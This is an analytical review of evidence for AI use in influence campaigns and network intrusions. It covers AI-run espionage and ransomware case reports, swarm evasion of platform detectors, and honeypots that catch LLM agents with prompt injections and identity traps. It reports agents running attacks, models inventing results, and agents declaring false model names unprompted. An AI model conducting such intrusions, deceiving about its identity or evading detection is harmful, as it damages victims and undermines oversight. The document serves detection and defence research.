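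To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. People who read either kind of article agreed with its main claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible whether they saw older or newer articles. The operation had therefore increased its output without an obvious loss of quality, at least on this subject.

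These results don't show that the site learned from its readers. The closest thing to optimization was a scoring step, visible in notes that the model left in the articles by mistake. The model gave one Fox News story 75 points because it was "of significant importance", and the operators presumably published the stories with high scores. In the notes, the model justifies the scores by the importance of the news and doesn't mention how many people had read or shared earlier articles. If the model considered only importance, readership had no effect on the scores. The response to the BBC's report was another case of restocking, in which similar sites posing as newspapers from other US cities appeared within months and used the same methods.

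Leaked text also exposed a Twitter botnet that Yang and Menczer described in 2023. Its accounts had posted a language model's refusals, which included statements that they came from an AI. The researchers inferred the use of AI from this text rather than from the accounts' posting speed or reactions. The leaks mainly identified the tool, whereas those at DC Weekly came with two years of earlier articles, which made it possible to measure what AI had changed. Such leaks are convincing evidence, but an operator can easily prevent them by deleting any post that contains a phrase like "as an AI language model", so researchers who rely on them will find the careless operators.

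### AI swarms: predictions and observations

Schroeder and colleagues predict influence campaigns that learn from their audiences. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied language, adapt in real time to engagement and other signals, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. They write that, with enough feedback, swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed.

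How fast a swarm could learn to persuade depends on its audience as well as its computers, and a campaign that almost nobody sees can't learn much, however fast its software is. Suppose that 1% of viewers like one version of a post and 1.5% like another. The swarm would need about 7,750 views of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A million such tests would take about 15.5 billion views. At 100 views per post, even one test would take 155 posts. A well-designed program could manage with fewer views by dropping weak versions early and by using the wording of replies, which contains more information than a like.

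Learning to avoid removal takes far fewer posts. If a platform removes 90% of the posts in one format and 50% of those in another, about 20 posts of each are enough for the same 80% chance. An optimizing swarm should therefore adapt to takedowns long before it adapts to people's opinions, and a platform could look for this by comparing how quickly a campaign reacts to each.

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade detectors that look for synchrony, because their agents would have different writing styles and posting rhythms. However, if a swarm copies successful posts across its accounts, many of them must move towards the same argument or format after it succeeds for one. Varied wording would hide some of this, and real people also imitate popular posts, so to identify a swarm the platform would have to compare its accounts with genuine users who saw the same post.

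The threat reports of 2026 describe several parts of a swarm:

| Predicted feature | Observed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities | Meta found fake people with matching AI-generated photos, videos and biographies |
| Varied content with a shared goal | An Israeli network used AI to write comments that fitted each post |
| Real-time adaptation to engagement | OpenAI found plans for "iterative testing" of topics, formats and audiences |
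| Little human oversight | The Israeli network automated its comments through an AI company's programming interface |
| Several platforms | OpenAI found posts from one Russian campaign on five platforms |

The evidence is weakest for real-time adaptation. The plans for testing come from work reports that operators in China asked ChatGPT to write or edit. The operators also wanted to prepare backup accounts and keep accounts' activities separate so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. These plans are direct evidence that they expected removals and intended to learn from results. But OpenAI doesn't report any test along with its result and a later change in tactics, and most of the posts it found got little or no engagement, so the operators may have had little to learn from. Work reports to a client may also overstate how careful the operators' methods are.

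The Israeli network ran 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, and its automated accounts commented on its own main accounts to make them look popular. The comments varied with the post, as personalized phishing varies with the victim, which is easy to mistake for adaptation. Meta doesn't report that they also varied with whether earlier comments had worked.

All the influence networks in Meta's August report used generative AI in some way, but Meta had not seen attackers of any kind use agentic AI "extensively at scale". Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May that influence operators used AI for ordinary work such as research, writing and translation, and had gained no breakthrough capabilities from it. By November, the group had reported that threat actors increasingly deploy autonomous multi-agent frameworks. That statement covers hackers and others as well as influence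 operators, but it makes the prediction more plausible than it was in the spring.

People still did much of the work in some recent campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published seems to have been their own original research. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI reported in August, operators used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank, but 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the think tank's website were copies of other people's work.

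These reports cover only campaigns that a company caught, so they can't rule out a swarm that has learned to avoid removal. The company that runs the language model is in the best position to find one, because it could see engagement figures going into the model and revised posts coming out. A swarm's operators can prevent this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and OpenAI says that one Chinese strategy for covert operations already emphasizes such models. Platforms would then have to infer the optimization from the posts alone.

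## Intrusions attributed to AI agents: the forensic case reports

A company that runs a language model can see what attackers ask it to do, while the attackers' victims see only the commands that reach their systems. Public reports of AI-run intrusions have come from both kinds of observer. In 2026, investigators also found several attackers' own files, which showed how the attackers used AI, so investigators didn't have to infer this from the speed or form of the attacks.

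### GTG-1002: evidence from the model's own logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company, which develops the Claude models, discovered in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using the programming tool Claude Code to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

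The operators built a harness that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and used the results to set further tasks. People picked the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The investigators based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several a second. They write that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". It does prove that nobody typed each request, but a high rate doesn't require fast reactions or any adaptation. Thirty copies of Claude that each take ten seconds per step would together make three requests a second. A program that asked Claude to describe each server on a fixed list of 10,000 could reach the same rate without using any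 answer to choose the next question.

Anthropic knew that AI was involved because the requests went to its own model, so it didn't have to infer this from their speed. It could also use its logs to check whether one request depended on the result of another. The investigators describe Claude trying stolen passwords on different systems and working out which ones gave access to what. A victim would have had to infer this feedback loop from scattered login attempts.

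The logs also showed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which the investigators read as confirmation that it was analyzing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. This is fairly weak evidence, since a person who asks for a short summary of a long file causes the same imbalance. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Invented results are typical of language models and would be strange in an ordinary scanning program, but the victims couldn't see them. The attacks relied mostly on standard open-source tools that human intruders also use.

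The figure of 80% to 90% depends on what is counted. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and the longest times do too, people supplied only 3% to 5% of the working time, less than the 10% to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to them. Their share of the commands might be smaller still, as it is for anyone who starts a network scanner. But Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so its logs would not include time that operators spent checking results in other programs.

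Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes two academics who doubt the figure. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thinks many of the details are plausible but the account as a whole is probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen calls the attack "a hybrid model" and thinks existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Anthropic published none of the logs, so outsiders can't settle the question. If Mitrokotsa is right about scripts, a victim could not have told from the attack's pace that an AI was involved.

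### Signs that an agent composed commands live

Michael Clark leads threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security software company, and his team saw its cases from the victim's side. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that began at an internet-facing programming notebook and ended at an internal database. In the last phase, the intruder opened eight sessions on an internal server within 113 seconds and copied the database's contents.

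Clark gives four reasons for believing that an LLM agent composed the commands during the session, instead of someone writing them beforehand. He sets aside speed and parallel connections, which he grants are common in sophisticated scripts.

Clark's evidence for an agent includes the intruder's choice of data. The intruder requested a list of the database's tables, copied one called "credential" eight seconds later, and then copied six tables at once. The six names resemble those in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, except that Langflow has no table called "credential". Nothing on the server identified the application, so Clark argues that an agent guessed the list of six names and that no prepared script would contain it.

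But the intruder had just asked for the names of all the tables. If the list included "credential", the intruder didn't need to guess, and a script that copies any table with a promising name would have done the same. If it didn't, the intruder ignored the list, which would be evidence against adaptation. Clark doesn't publish the list, but he writes that the attack "landed on a credential table", which suggests that the table existed.

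Another reason is a comment in Chinese at the start of one block of commands, meaning "See what else we can do." The comment looks like a language model's planning, but a model can also write comments like this in a script prepared in advance. Clark accepts that a person might leave one, but not while sending commands from six internet addresses at "sub-second cadence". By his own account, however, the attacker sent traffic through Cloudflare's network, which spread it over several addresses, so one person's commands could have arrived in the same way.

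The tempo is also unclear. Clark writes in the same paragraph that the intruder sent one block every 10 seconds, but the five blocks he gives times for are 8 to 22 seconds apart, and eight sessions in 113 seconds are about 16 seconds apart on average. Gaps of that length are consistent with an LLM agent, which usually needs a few seconds to read a result and write the next command. Gaps of under a second would suggest a script, unless several agents were working in parallel. A person could hardly type the commands that fast, but could paste in prepared blocks.

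Clark's third reason is the format of the commands. The intruder put separators between results, limited the length of some outputs and switched off features meant for human readers. Clark concedes that any one of these habits could appear in a careful person's script, but he considers five of them together decisive. The habits aren't independent evidence, though, because anyone who writes commands for a program to read will tend to adopt several at once. The intruder also discarded many error messages, which an adaptive attacker could have used as feedback.

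The last reason, that the intruder used what it had just found, is the best evidence of feedback. One command displayed a file with the database password, and a query 13 seconds later used that password. The intruder also picked a stored secret from a list it had received 20 seconds earlier. As Clark acknowledges, a script could extract such values too, and for a password file in a standard format this would take only a few lines of code.

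A person could also have intervened during the pause before the attacker first used the stolen cloud credentials. The intrusion took just over 68 minutes from the first connection to the last session, although Clark puts it at under an hour. He gives the length of the pause as 48 minutes in one place and four minutes in another. In 48 minutes, a person could have read the stolen data and had a chatbot write a script for the rest of the attack. The commands would then look AI-written and fit the victim, even though no AI was choosing them live.

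### JADEPUFFER's 31-second correction

JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator of a ransomware attack in June 2026. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from beginning to end. The evidence of adaptation is better than in the May case because it includes exact times for both a failure and the intruder's response.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
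|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created an administrator account on the victim's configuration server |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in with the new account and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried a default login, and encoded a simpler password by the same method as before |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and recreated it with the simpler password, encoded by a different method |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in successfully |

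The server stores passwords in encoded form. According to Clark, the intruder's program called a second program to do the encoding, but the call failed, which left the account with a blank password on file. The corrected version, which was 15 lines long and came 31 seconds after the failed login, did the encoding itself and checked that the necessary software was available.

The speed is strong evidence against a person working unaided, and how well the change fit the problem is evidence against a script, as in the invented example of an intruder who drops a rejected option after forty seconds. A prepared fallback is especially unlikely here because the fault was in the attacker's own code, and an author who had expected it would probably have used the working method from the start.

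The diagnosis was less certain than the timeline suggests. The correction changed both the password and the encoding method, so the successful login doesn't show which had been wrong. Clark says only what would have happened "if" the second program was missing. Twelve seconds after the failure, the intruder was still using the old method. That attempt may have returned an empty result and exposed the fault, in which case the agent found the cause by trial and error. This would still be adaptation, because the next attempt depended on the last result.

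A person using an AI assistant is harder to rule out than a person working alone. Someone with practice could paste an error message into a chatbot and paste the answer back in about half a minute. Clark writes that a human operator would need much longer than 31 seconds, but he is describing someone who diagnoses the problem and drafts the code without help. The amount of work is a better argument against a person with an assistant. The intruder ran more than 600 separate programs, and at 31 seconds each, a person would have been copying and pasting for over five hours without a break. Clark says that the programs came in "a compressed window" but doesn't say how long it was.

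Clark describes several more corrections. When a storage service replied in an unexpected format, the next program could read that format. When a built-in safeguard stopped the victim's database from deleting some data, the next program dealt with that safeguard. These are familiar errors, so a script's author might have prepared for them. The corrections are also hard to judge without knowing how many of the 600 programs failed and what usually followed a failure. A few well-aimed corrections are impressive if there were five failures, but less so if there were 200 and the intruder mostly repeated the same mistake.

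He also argues from the comments in the programs. They gave the purpose of each step and ranked databases by expected return, which people rarely do in code that they will run once. One comment identified a particular database as the largest, so whoever or whatever wrote it already knew something about this victim. According to another, the data was already backed up to the attacker's server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this, so the comments are better evidence of who wrote the code than of what the attack achieved.

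He also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the intruder acted on text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The planted text suggests that the first machine the intruder entered was a decoy, but he publishes neither the text nor the response. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) gives more detail about an earlier case, from 29 May. The team had hidden a marker in an error message, and the intruder requested the address that the marker mentioned. Clark says a person would probably have overlooked the marker. However, a simple program that requests every address it finds would also have requested this one. Evidence of this kind doesn't depend on speed, and experiments with known attackers can measure how reliable it is.

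The last clue is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is a standard example from developer documentation, so a language model could easily have memorized it. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions. Clark can't tell whether the model reproduced the example by mistake or the operator controls the address.

Whoever owns the address, the attack was a poor way to make money. The program displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have restored the data. The intruder quickly corrected a failed login but apparently didn't notice that it had not kept the key. The agent probably received quick feedback on whether each command worked but none on whether the victim would pay. That is a likelier explanation than an intent to destroy data, which an observer might infer from the results.

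### How much of JADEPUFFER was autonomous

WatchGuard, a security company, says on its *Ransomware* reference page that most of what is known about JADEPUFFER comes from Sysdig's research. Sysdig has an interest in a dramatic finding because it sells products that detect such attacks, and its report recommends this kind of detection. Nobody else has published logs of the attack. But Sysdig published enough timing data and code for readers to check its reasoning, which Anthropic had not done for GTG-1002.

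Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes her colleague Aaron Walton of the security company Expel. Walton objects that a person directed the model, and that people are using a name for the operator as a name for the software. He thinks the operator was unskilled, because nobody had arranged to keep the decryption keys. He also says the operator didn't provide their own Bitcoin address, which is true only if the address in the ransom note belongs to somebody else.

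Clark largely agrees about the human's role. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, he says that a human chose the victim, provided the servers and pointed the agent at its target. The agent also had an administrator's password for the victim's database that it hadn't found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. He still describes the attack as "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making". His evidence supports this for the steps between the start of the operation and the ransom note, while Walton is concerned with who started it. The victim's records show that the human and the agent adapted as a combined system, but they are a poor guide to which of them made which decisions, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of a human and a robot assistant.

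The operator soon returned to the same machine. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, links the two attacks by the contact address in the ransom notes. After an attempt to download the new ransomware failed, the intruder wrote seven versions of a workaround program in about five and a half minutes, at intervals of 22 seconds to almost two and a half minutes. Clark reports that each version corrected a specific failure in the previous one, so this is a longer record of adaptation than the single corrected login.

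The ransomware was now a professional-looking program that targeted about 180 types of file, including trained AI models. It protected its encryption key so that the attacker could later recover it, which fixed the worst flaw of the first attack. Clark concludes that the operator had matured "in only a matter of days". The intruder did use the new program within days, but may have bought it, or started work on it before the first attack. The latency of the revisions inside the session was measured, but it is unknown when work on the ransomware began.

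### Attackers who exposed their own files

Some investigators have been able to read the attacker's own records. In a report of 30 July 2026, Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the DeepSeek model in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. After the attacker sent it a command through Telegram, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which made the attacker's tools, target lists and session logs public. "So, we could see them testing and trying various attacks," Unit 42's Andy Piazza says in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

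The log of one session, from 7 May, directly records the kind of reasoning that Sysdig had to infer. The agent looked for vulnerable copies of Langflow, found that they lacked a setting the attack needed, and wrote that it was stuck. It then compared how widely ten families of software were used and which published attacks were popular, and chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. It sampled roughly 100 of about 25,000 Chinese n8n systems, checked about 40 and found three with a vulnerable version. None of the three allowed the attack without a login, and the recovered log ends there.

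The change from Langflow to n8n was clearly adaptation, because the agent recorded its failure on Langflow and gave it as the reason for the change. Unit 42 recovered no operator instructions issued after the initial task, though some may have been lost. The owners of the systems the agent tested could hardly have noticed the adaptation. The owner of one n8n system would have seen a version check and perhaps a failed attempt, which a simple scanner could have produced, while the failure that led to the change had happened on somebody else's Langflow server.

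The AI-run attacks in this campaign also failed. Working without the agent, the attacker took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 programming notebooks, using the same software flaw as the intruder in Sysdig's May case. The choice of flaw is therefore not evidence for or against AI use. AI may still have helped with this manual work, because the attacker had given OpenAI's programming tool Codex access to the folders where they developed attacks, but no chat logs survived to show how they used it.

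Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but the session log gives little support for that figure. At two minutes each, 40 version checks would take a person 80 minutes, and comparing ten products might take a day. The agent was much faster than a person, though Unit 42 didn't time a person doing the same work.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a second Unit 42 case, in which a ransomware attacker claimed during negotiations to have used advanced AI models and agent software. An attacker demanding money has reasons to exaggerate, but the investigators also found notes that agents had passed to one another, signs of parallel requests to several AI models, and scripts that an AI had probably written. On the attacker's instructions, the agents also left the victim an 80-page report on its security weaknesses.

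That intrusion took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that people would normally need about two weeks for the same work. Two weeks is 336 hours, or more than 33 times as long, but a person working eight-hour weekdays would be active for only 80 of those hours. Some of an AI agent's apparent speed therefore comes from working without breaks. Scripts can also run without breaks, so an attack that continues through the night is evidence of automation, but not specifically of a language model.

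Open folders have exposed other attackers. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes files found on a Chinese-speaking crime group's server, including an AI-written guide to one kind of attack and scripts for carrying it out. One section of the guide is a written record of learning from failure. It explains why one method of checking whether an attack had worked was useless and recommends another. But the guide contains instructions for the attacker to follow, so a person was still doing part of the work, and Talos calls the operation "semi-autonomous".

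Cisco Talos is more cautious in *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE, a cross-platform implant with Linux rootkit and BYOVD capabilities*, where it has less evidence. Working from the source code of the same group's malware, Talos says only that AI "may have" helped produce parts of it. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, Hunt.io and the journalist Bob Diachenko describe an agent that ran unsupervised in an espionage operation and was also discovered through an open folder.

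Evidence that an attacker used AI does not establish what the AI was used for. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines a collection of prompts and coding sessions that, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed online. One of them secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once. This attacker used AI throughout their servers, but the conversations concern other jobs, such as repairing a login system, and Talos could not connect the AI to the mining software. An investigator who found only the AI tools and the mining software on the same server might easily have assumed that the AI had built the mining software.

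The same collection includes a bulk-mail operation that comes close to the A/B testing that Barracuda suspected. At the operator's request, an AI had built a sending program that rotated five subject lines in a fixed order and recorded how many messages with each one were sent, delivered and opened. The operator was therefore collecting the feedback that an optimizer needs, but Cisco Talos doesn't report that the program ever began to favor the most successful subject line. Recipients would have seen only that the subject lines varied, and they couldn't have told from the rotation that an AI had written the program.

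All these discoveries depended on a mistake or an admission by the attacker, so they are probably a poor sample of AI-run attacks. Investigators could still use the exposed logs to test the reasoning in the Sysdig cases by comparing them with the victims' records of the same attacks. The comparison could show how often the signs Clark relies on appear when an agent is known to be choosing the commands, and whether those signs are missing from the same attacker's manual work.

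### How common AI-run intrusions are

The cases in these reports are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified each account's uses of AI according to ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques.

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network). Victims of the other attackers might face AI-written malware but would usually have no AI-chosen responses to observe. This affects the starting probability in Bayes' rule. If, say, half of all intruders used AI in some way, and they resembled the banned accounts, about 3% of all intruders would be using it for lateral movement,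 and some of those would only be asking for advice.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Their rating combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify and could not see attackers who used other companies' models.

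GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues say it stood out because an agent connected the techniques and decided in real time what to do next. The catalog has no entries for such decisions, so an investigator who lists the techniques in an intrusion will leave out the order and timing of the steps, which contain most of the evidence of an optimizer.

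The data end in March 2026, before the Sysdig and Unit 42 cases, so the starting probability may now be higher. Unit 42 expects attackers to increasingly add AI agents to their tools, and Clark expects more campaigns like JADEPUFFER. These are forecasts by companies that sell defenses, not counts of attacks. Neither company's ransomware case involved new techniques. Clark says none of JADEPUFFER's techniques were novel or sophisticated, and the attacker in Unit 42's case didn't need a previously unknown software flaw.

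According to Clark, agents let attackers try every old, known flaw against neglected systems with almost no effort. A script can also keep trying with almost no effort from the attacker, so persistence alone doesn't identify an AI agent. But an intruder who keeps trying leaves a longer record of failures, and investigators can check whether the attempt after each failure was a response to it.

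## Honeypot and laboratory experiments with known attackers

Investigators of a real intrusion rarely learn for certain what the attacker was, so they can rarely check their conclusions. In an experiment, the researcher supplies the attacker and knows whether it is a script, a person or an LLM agent, and can therefore count how often a test misses an agent or mistakes a script or a person for one. The experiments so far contain much more data on missed or misidentified agents than on false alarms.

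### A question with a time limit

A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe an early honeypot for catching LLM agents, which they ran for about three months on ten internet addresses. It imitated a poorly protected server, and its login message, files and command outputs contained prompt injections, which are text meant to give a language model new instructions. One injection mentioned a secret command that had to include the name of the first US president.

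Reworr and Volkov assumed that ordinary bots can't answer such a question and that people can't answer it as fast as a language model. To set a time limit, they tested their own agents, which used GPT-4o and typically replied within 1.7 seconds. But most of the bots that attacked the honeypot also responded within 1.7 seconds. The time limit can therefore exclude people, but excluding these bots depends on the question alone.

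The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and in eight cases the visitor followed the injected instructions. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person following the instructions. By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three that had also met the time limit. The 14 are a count of attempts, which came from only seven addresses, so there were probably fewer than 14 separate attackers.

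The rate of suspected agents fell slightly over that period, from 0.98 to 0.84 per million interactions. Newer models may respond differently to injections, so this doesn't show that AI attacks became rarer. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models against a server with a published injection that asked for the model's name. No model gave its own name in any of the 30 runs. The researchers excluded nine runs from their analysis of suspicion because the agent had seen the word "trap" in the name of the laboratory's machine. In the other 21, every agent recognized the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or trap because of it.

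In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) provide data on both of the honeypot's assumptions. They gave eight language models 100 questions about written reports with a median length of 820 words. The models answered 96.5% correctly. A simple script that looked for text near matching keywords answered 21% correctly, and another script answered 4%. If success on each question were independent, requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce the better script's pass rate to less than 1% and the models' pass rate to about 90%.

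The models' median answering times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, with only two of the eight below 1.7 seconds. Reading 820 words takes a person over three minutes, so a honeypot with a question about a long text could allow a minute for the answer and still exclude most people. Speed is much less useful for telling agents from people when there is less to read. When Xu and Li had people, scripts and agents shop on a test website, the median time between a visit's first and last requests was 39 seconds for people, 44 for agents and four for scripts.

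A correct answer also shows only that a language model (or a patient person) answered the question. Xu and Li point out that a client may use a model to answer the question and a script for everything else.

### Traps that require a name and some writing

Pasquini and colleagues replaced the injections with requirements that look like ordinary parts of a service. One of their decoys is a server that offers passwords and keys for electrical substations through MCP, a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. To open a session, the visitor must state which language model it runs on, and the server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models. It then requires several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it releases the keys. The agent produces this evidence while doing its own task, so the defender doesn't have to give it another task.

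The researchers attacked three such traps with 15 models. They ran most of the models in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and control loop. The tasks ranged from listing vulnerabilities to leaving a way back in.

The agents gave at least one false name in 32% of the runs, even though nobody had told them to, and 13 of the 15 models at some point named an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, Grok-4.6 sent 69 differently written names in 123 attempts, and its true name only once. The researchers therefore accepted the first name that was not on a list of common false ones. This rule was right in 89% of the runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name.

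Their other method uses the texts. It counts sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to those that appear in few texts. Averaging these counts over a session gives a list of numbers f. Each known model m has a template Tₘ, calculated in the same way from earlier sessions, and μ is the average over all the earlier sessions. The program chooses the model with the highest value of

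cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is higher when the session and the template differ from the average in similar ways, such as when both use "rollback" unusually often.

| Method | Correct on the MCP trap | Correct on a second trap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% |
| Text | 45% | 54% |
| Text, with a kind of task not used in training | 36% | 54% |
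| Text, with a harness not used in training | 41% | 51% |
| Declared name, or text if there is no valid name | 91% | 92% |

The combined accuracy is about 90%, compared with 7% for random guessing, so the texts contain information about the model. But most of that accuracy comes from agents that state their own name.

The researchers then told six models to give a particular false name, and the models did so in 92% of these runs. The accuracy of the declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of the text method fell only from 81% to 77%. When the program ignored any name for which it had no template, its combined accuracy was 79%. None of the false names in this experiment had a template, and the templates came from runs with the same models, harnesses and task. Since the text method was right in only about half of the main runs, 77% is probably too optimistic for an unfamiliar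 attack.

All the attackers in these tests were LLM agents, and the text method has no category for any other kind of attacker. If a person wrote the log entry, the program would return the name of the model whose template matched it most closely.

### Adaptation by a known agent

The trap records also show how a known agent responds to failure, which investigators of real intrusions have had to infer. In one run, the MCP trap refused a text from the model Kimi-K3 as too short, and the agent sent a longer version five seconds later. The trap was programmed to refuse another text once regardless of its content, and the agent sent a new version nine seconds after that refusal. The first change addressed the reason for the refusal, but no change could have done so the second time because nothing was wrong with the text. Both responses took much longer than the 1.7-second limit but less time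 than the 31-second correction in the JADEPUFFER attack.

When the agent moved on to the next substation, it reused its earlier texts with the name changed. An observer who saw only this part of the session could easily have mistaken the agent for a script filling in a template. The agent already had texts that worked and little reason to change them, so most of the evidence of adaptation came earlier in the session.

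This adaptation happens within a single session, and few experiments cover longer periods. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) exposed a learning adversary to defenses of different strengths on an isolated network and found that blacklisting produced no selection pressure. Luo built both the attacker and the main defense, so the result may depend on Luo's design choices.

### Timing the harness

The harness had little effect on an agent's writing, so Pasquini and colleagues built another trap to identify the harness from how it handles commands. The trap imitates a system for updating many computers. It takes 150 seconds to answer one request that should be quick, and records whether the visitor waits, disconnects or starts doing something else. The researchers examined the code of about twenty harnesses, and only one disconnects after 30 seconds. Like the drones' maneuvers in the radar test, the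 delay is a probe, but it reveals a software setting rather than a goal.

The trap also leaks three passwords or keys in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it, each in its own way. If the visitor later tries to log in with a shortened key, how it was shortened can identify the harness. The trap also checks whether the visitor makes several requests at once or waits for each answer.

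These rules identified the correct harness, out of four, in 92% of the runs. The published percentages imply 66 of 72 runs, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 96%. In 44% of the runs, the rules used signs that the model could not have produced by itself, and these were never wrong. In most of the rest, they used weaker signs, such as whether requests overlapped, which also depends on how many requests the model makes at a time. One of the four harnesses, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the rules may partly have identified the model rather than the harness.

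Timing works well here because each harness has a default limit that its users seldom change. The time an attacker takes to think of a new approach is much less regular. A timing match identifies the software but doesn't show how much the model decides.

### Recognizing models from commands and clicks

Other researchers have identified models from their ordinary actions. Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay that Pasquini and colleagues describe, identifies an agent's model family from the commands the agent types on a honeypot. It was correct in 98% of sessions, but these involved only seven models, each from a different family, all attacking in the same scenario. The training and test sessions were also of the same kind, which makes the task easier than recognizing an agent with a new goal.

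*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless agents that looked up facts on Wikipedia or shopped on Amazon. A small program in each web page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. A classifier tried to identify from these records which of 14 models was controlling the browser. Its F₁ score, which reflects both missed and wrong identifications, averaged about 75%. The lowest score was 45%, and the highest was 96%, for the easiest model to identify on one set of tasks.

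The classifier needed a fairly long record. Its average score was 27% after ten events and 56% after 50. Many intrusions in which an agent tries one way in and leaves would be too short for this method.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the classifier's most useful features were how much the agent's pauses varied and how long it took to start. When the researchers added random delays, accuracy fell sharply, but it largely recovered after they retrained the classifier on delayed sessions. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and which keys it used, and in this experiment that evidence was more durable than timing.

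Changing the harness reduced performance more. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, though training on both raised the score to between 74% and 81%. The text method in *Say Shibboleth* lost at most four percentage points on an unfamiliar harness. An agent's tempo therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and harness, while its writing style depends mostly on the model.

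A defender using such a classifier may also attribute a new model's sessions to an older model. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it. When the researchers left it out of the training data, the classifier was worse than chance at marking it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks.

### Finding agents in ordinary traffic

Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the website already knew its visitor was an agent, and their study included no people or ordinary bots. Telling 14 agents apart doesn't require knowing what distinguishes them all from people and scripts, which is a harder problem that a defender usually has to solve first.

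*FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with people on a decoy website, where both groups booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. The browser's technical details were less useful because several agents shared them.

Xu and Li's shopping experiment involved 12 people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent. They trained four classifiers on 40 features of a visit and tested them on 600 visits. All four recognized every person, and the best one made no errors. But two labeled about 13% of the scripts' visits as agents. One of these two made all 47 of its errors on a single shopping task, where it misclassified 39% of the scripts' visits. A false-positive rate measured on one task may therefore greatly underestimate the rate on another.

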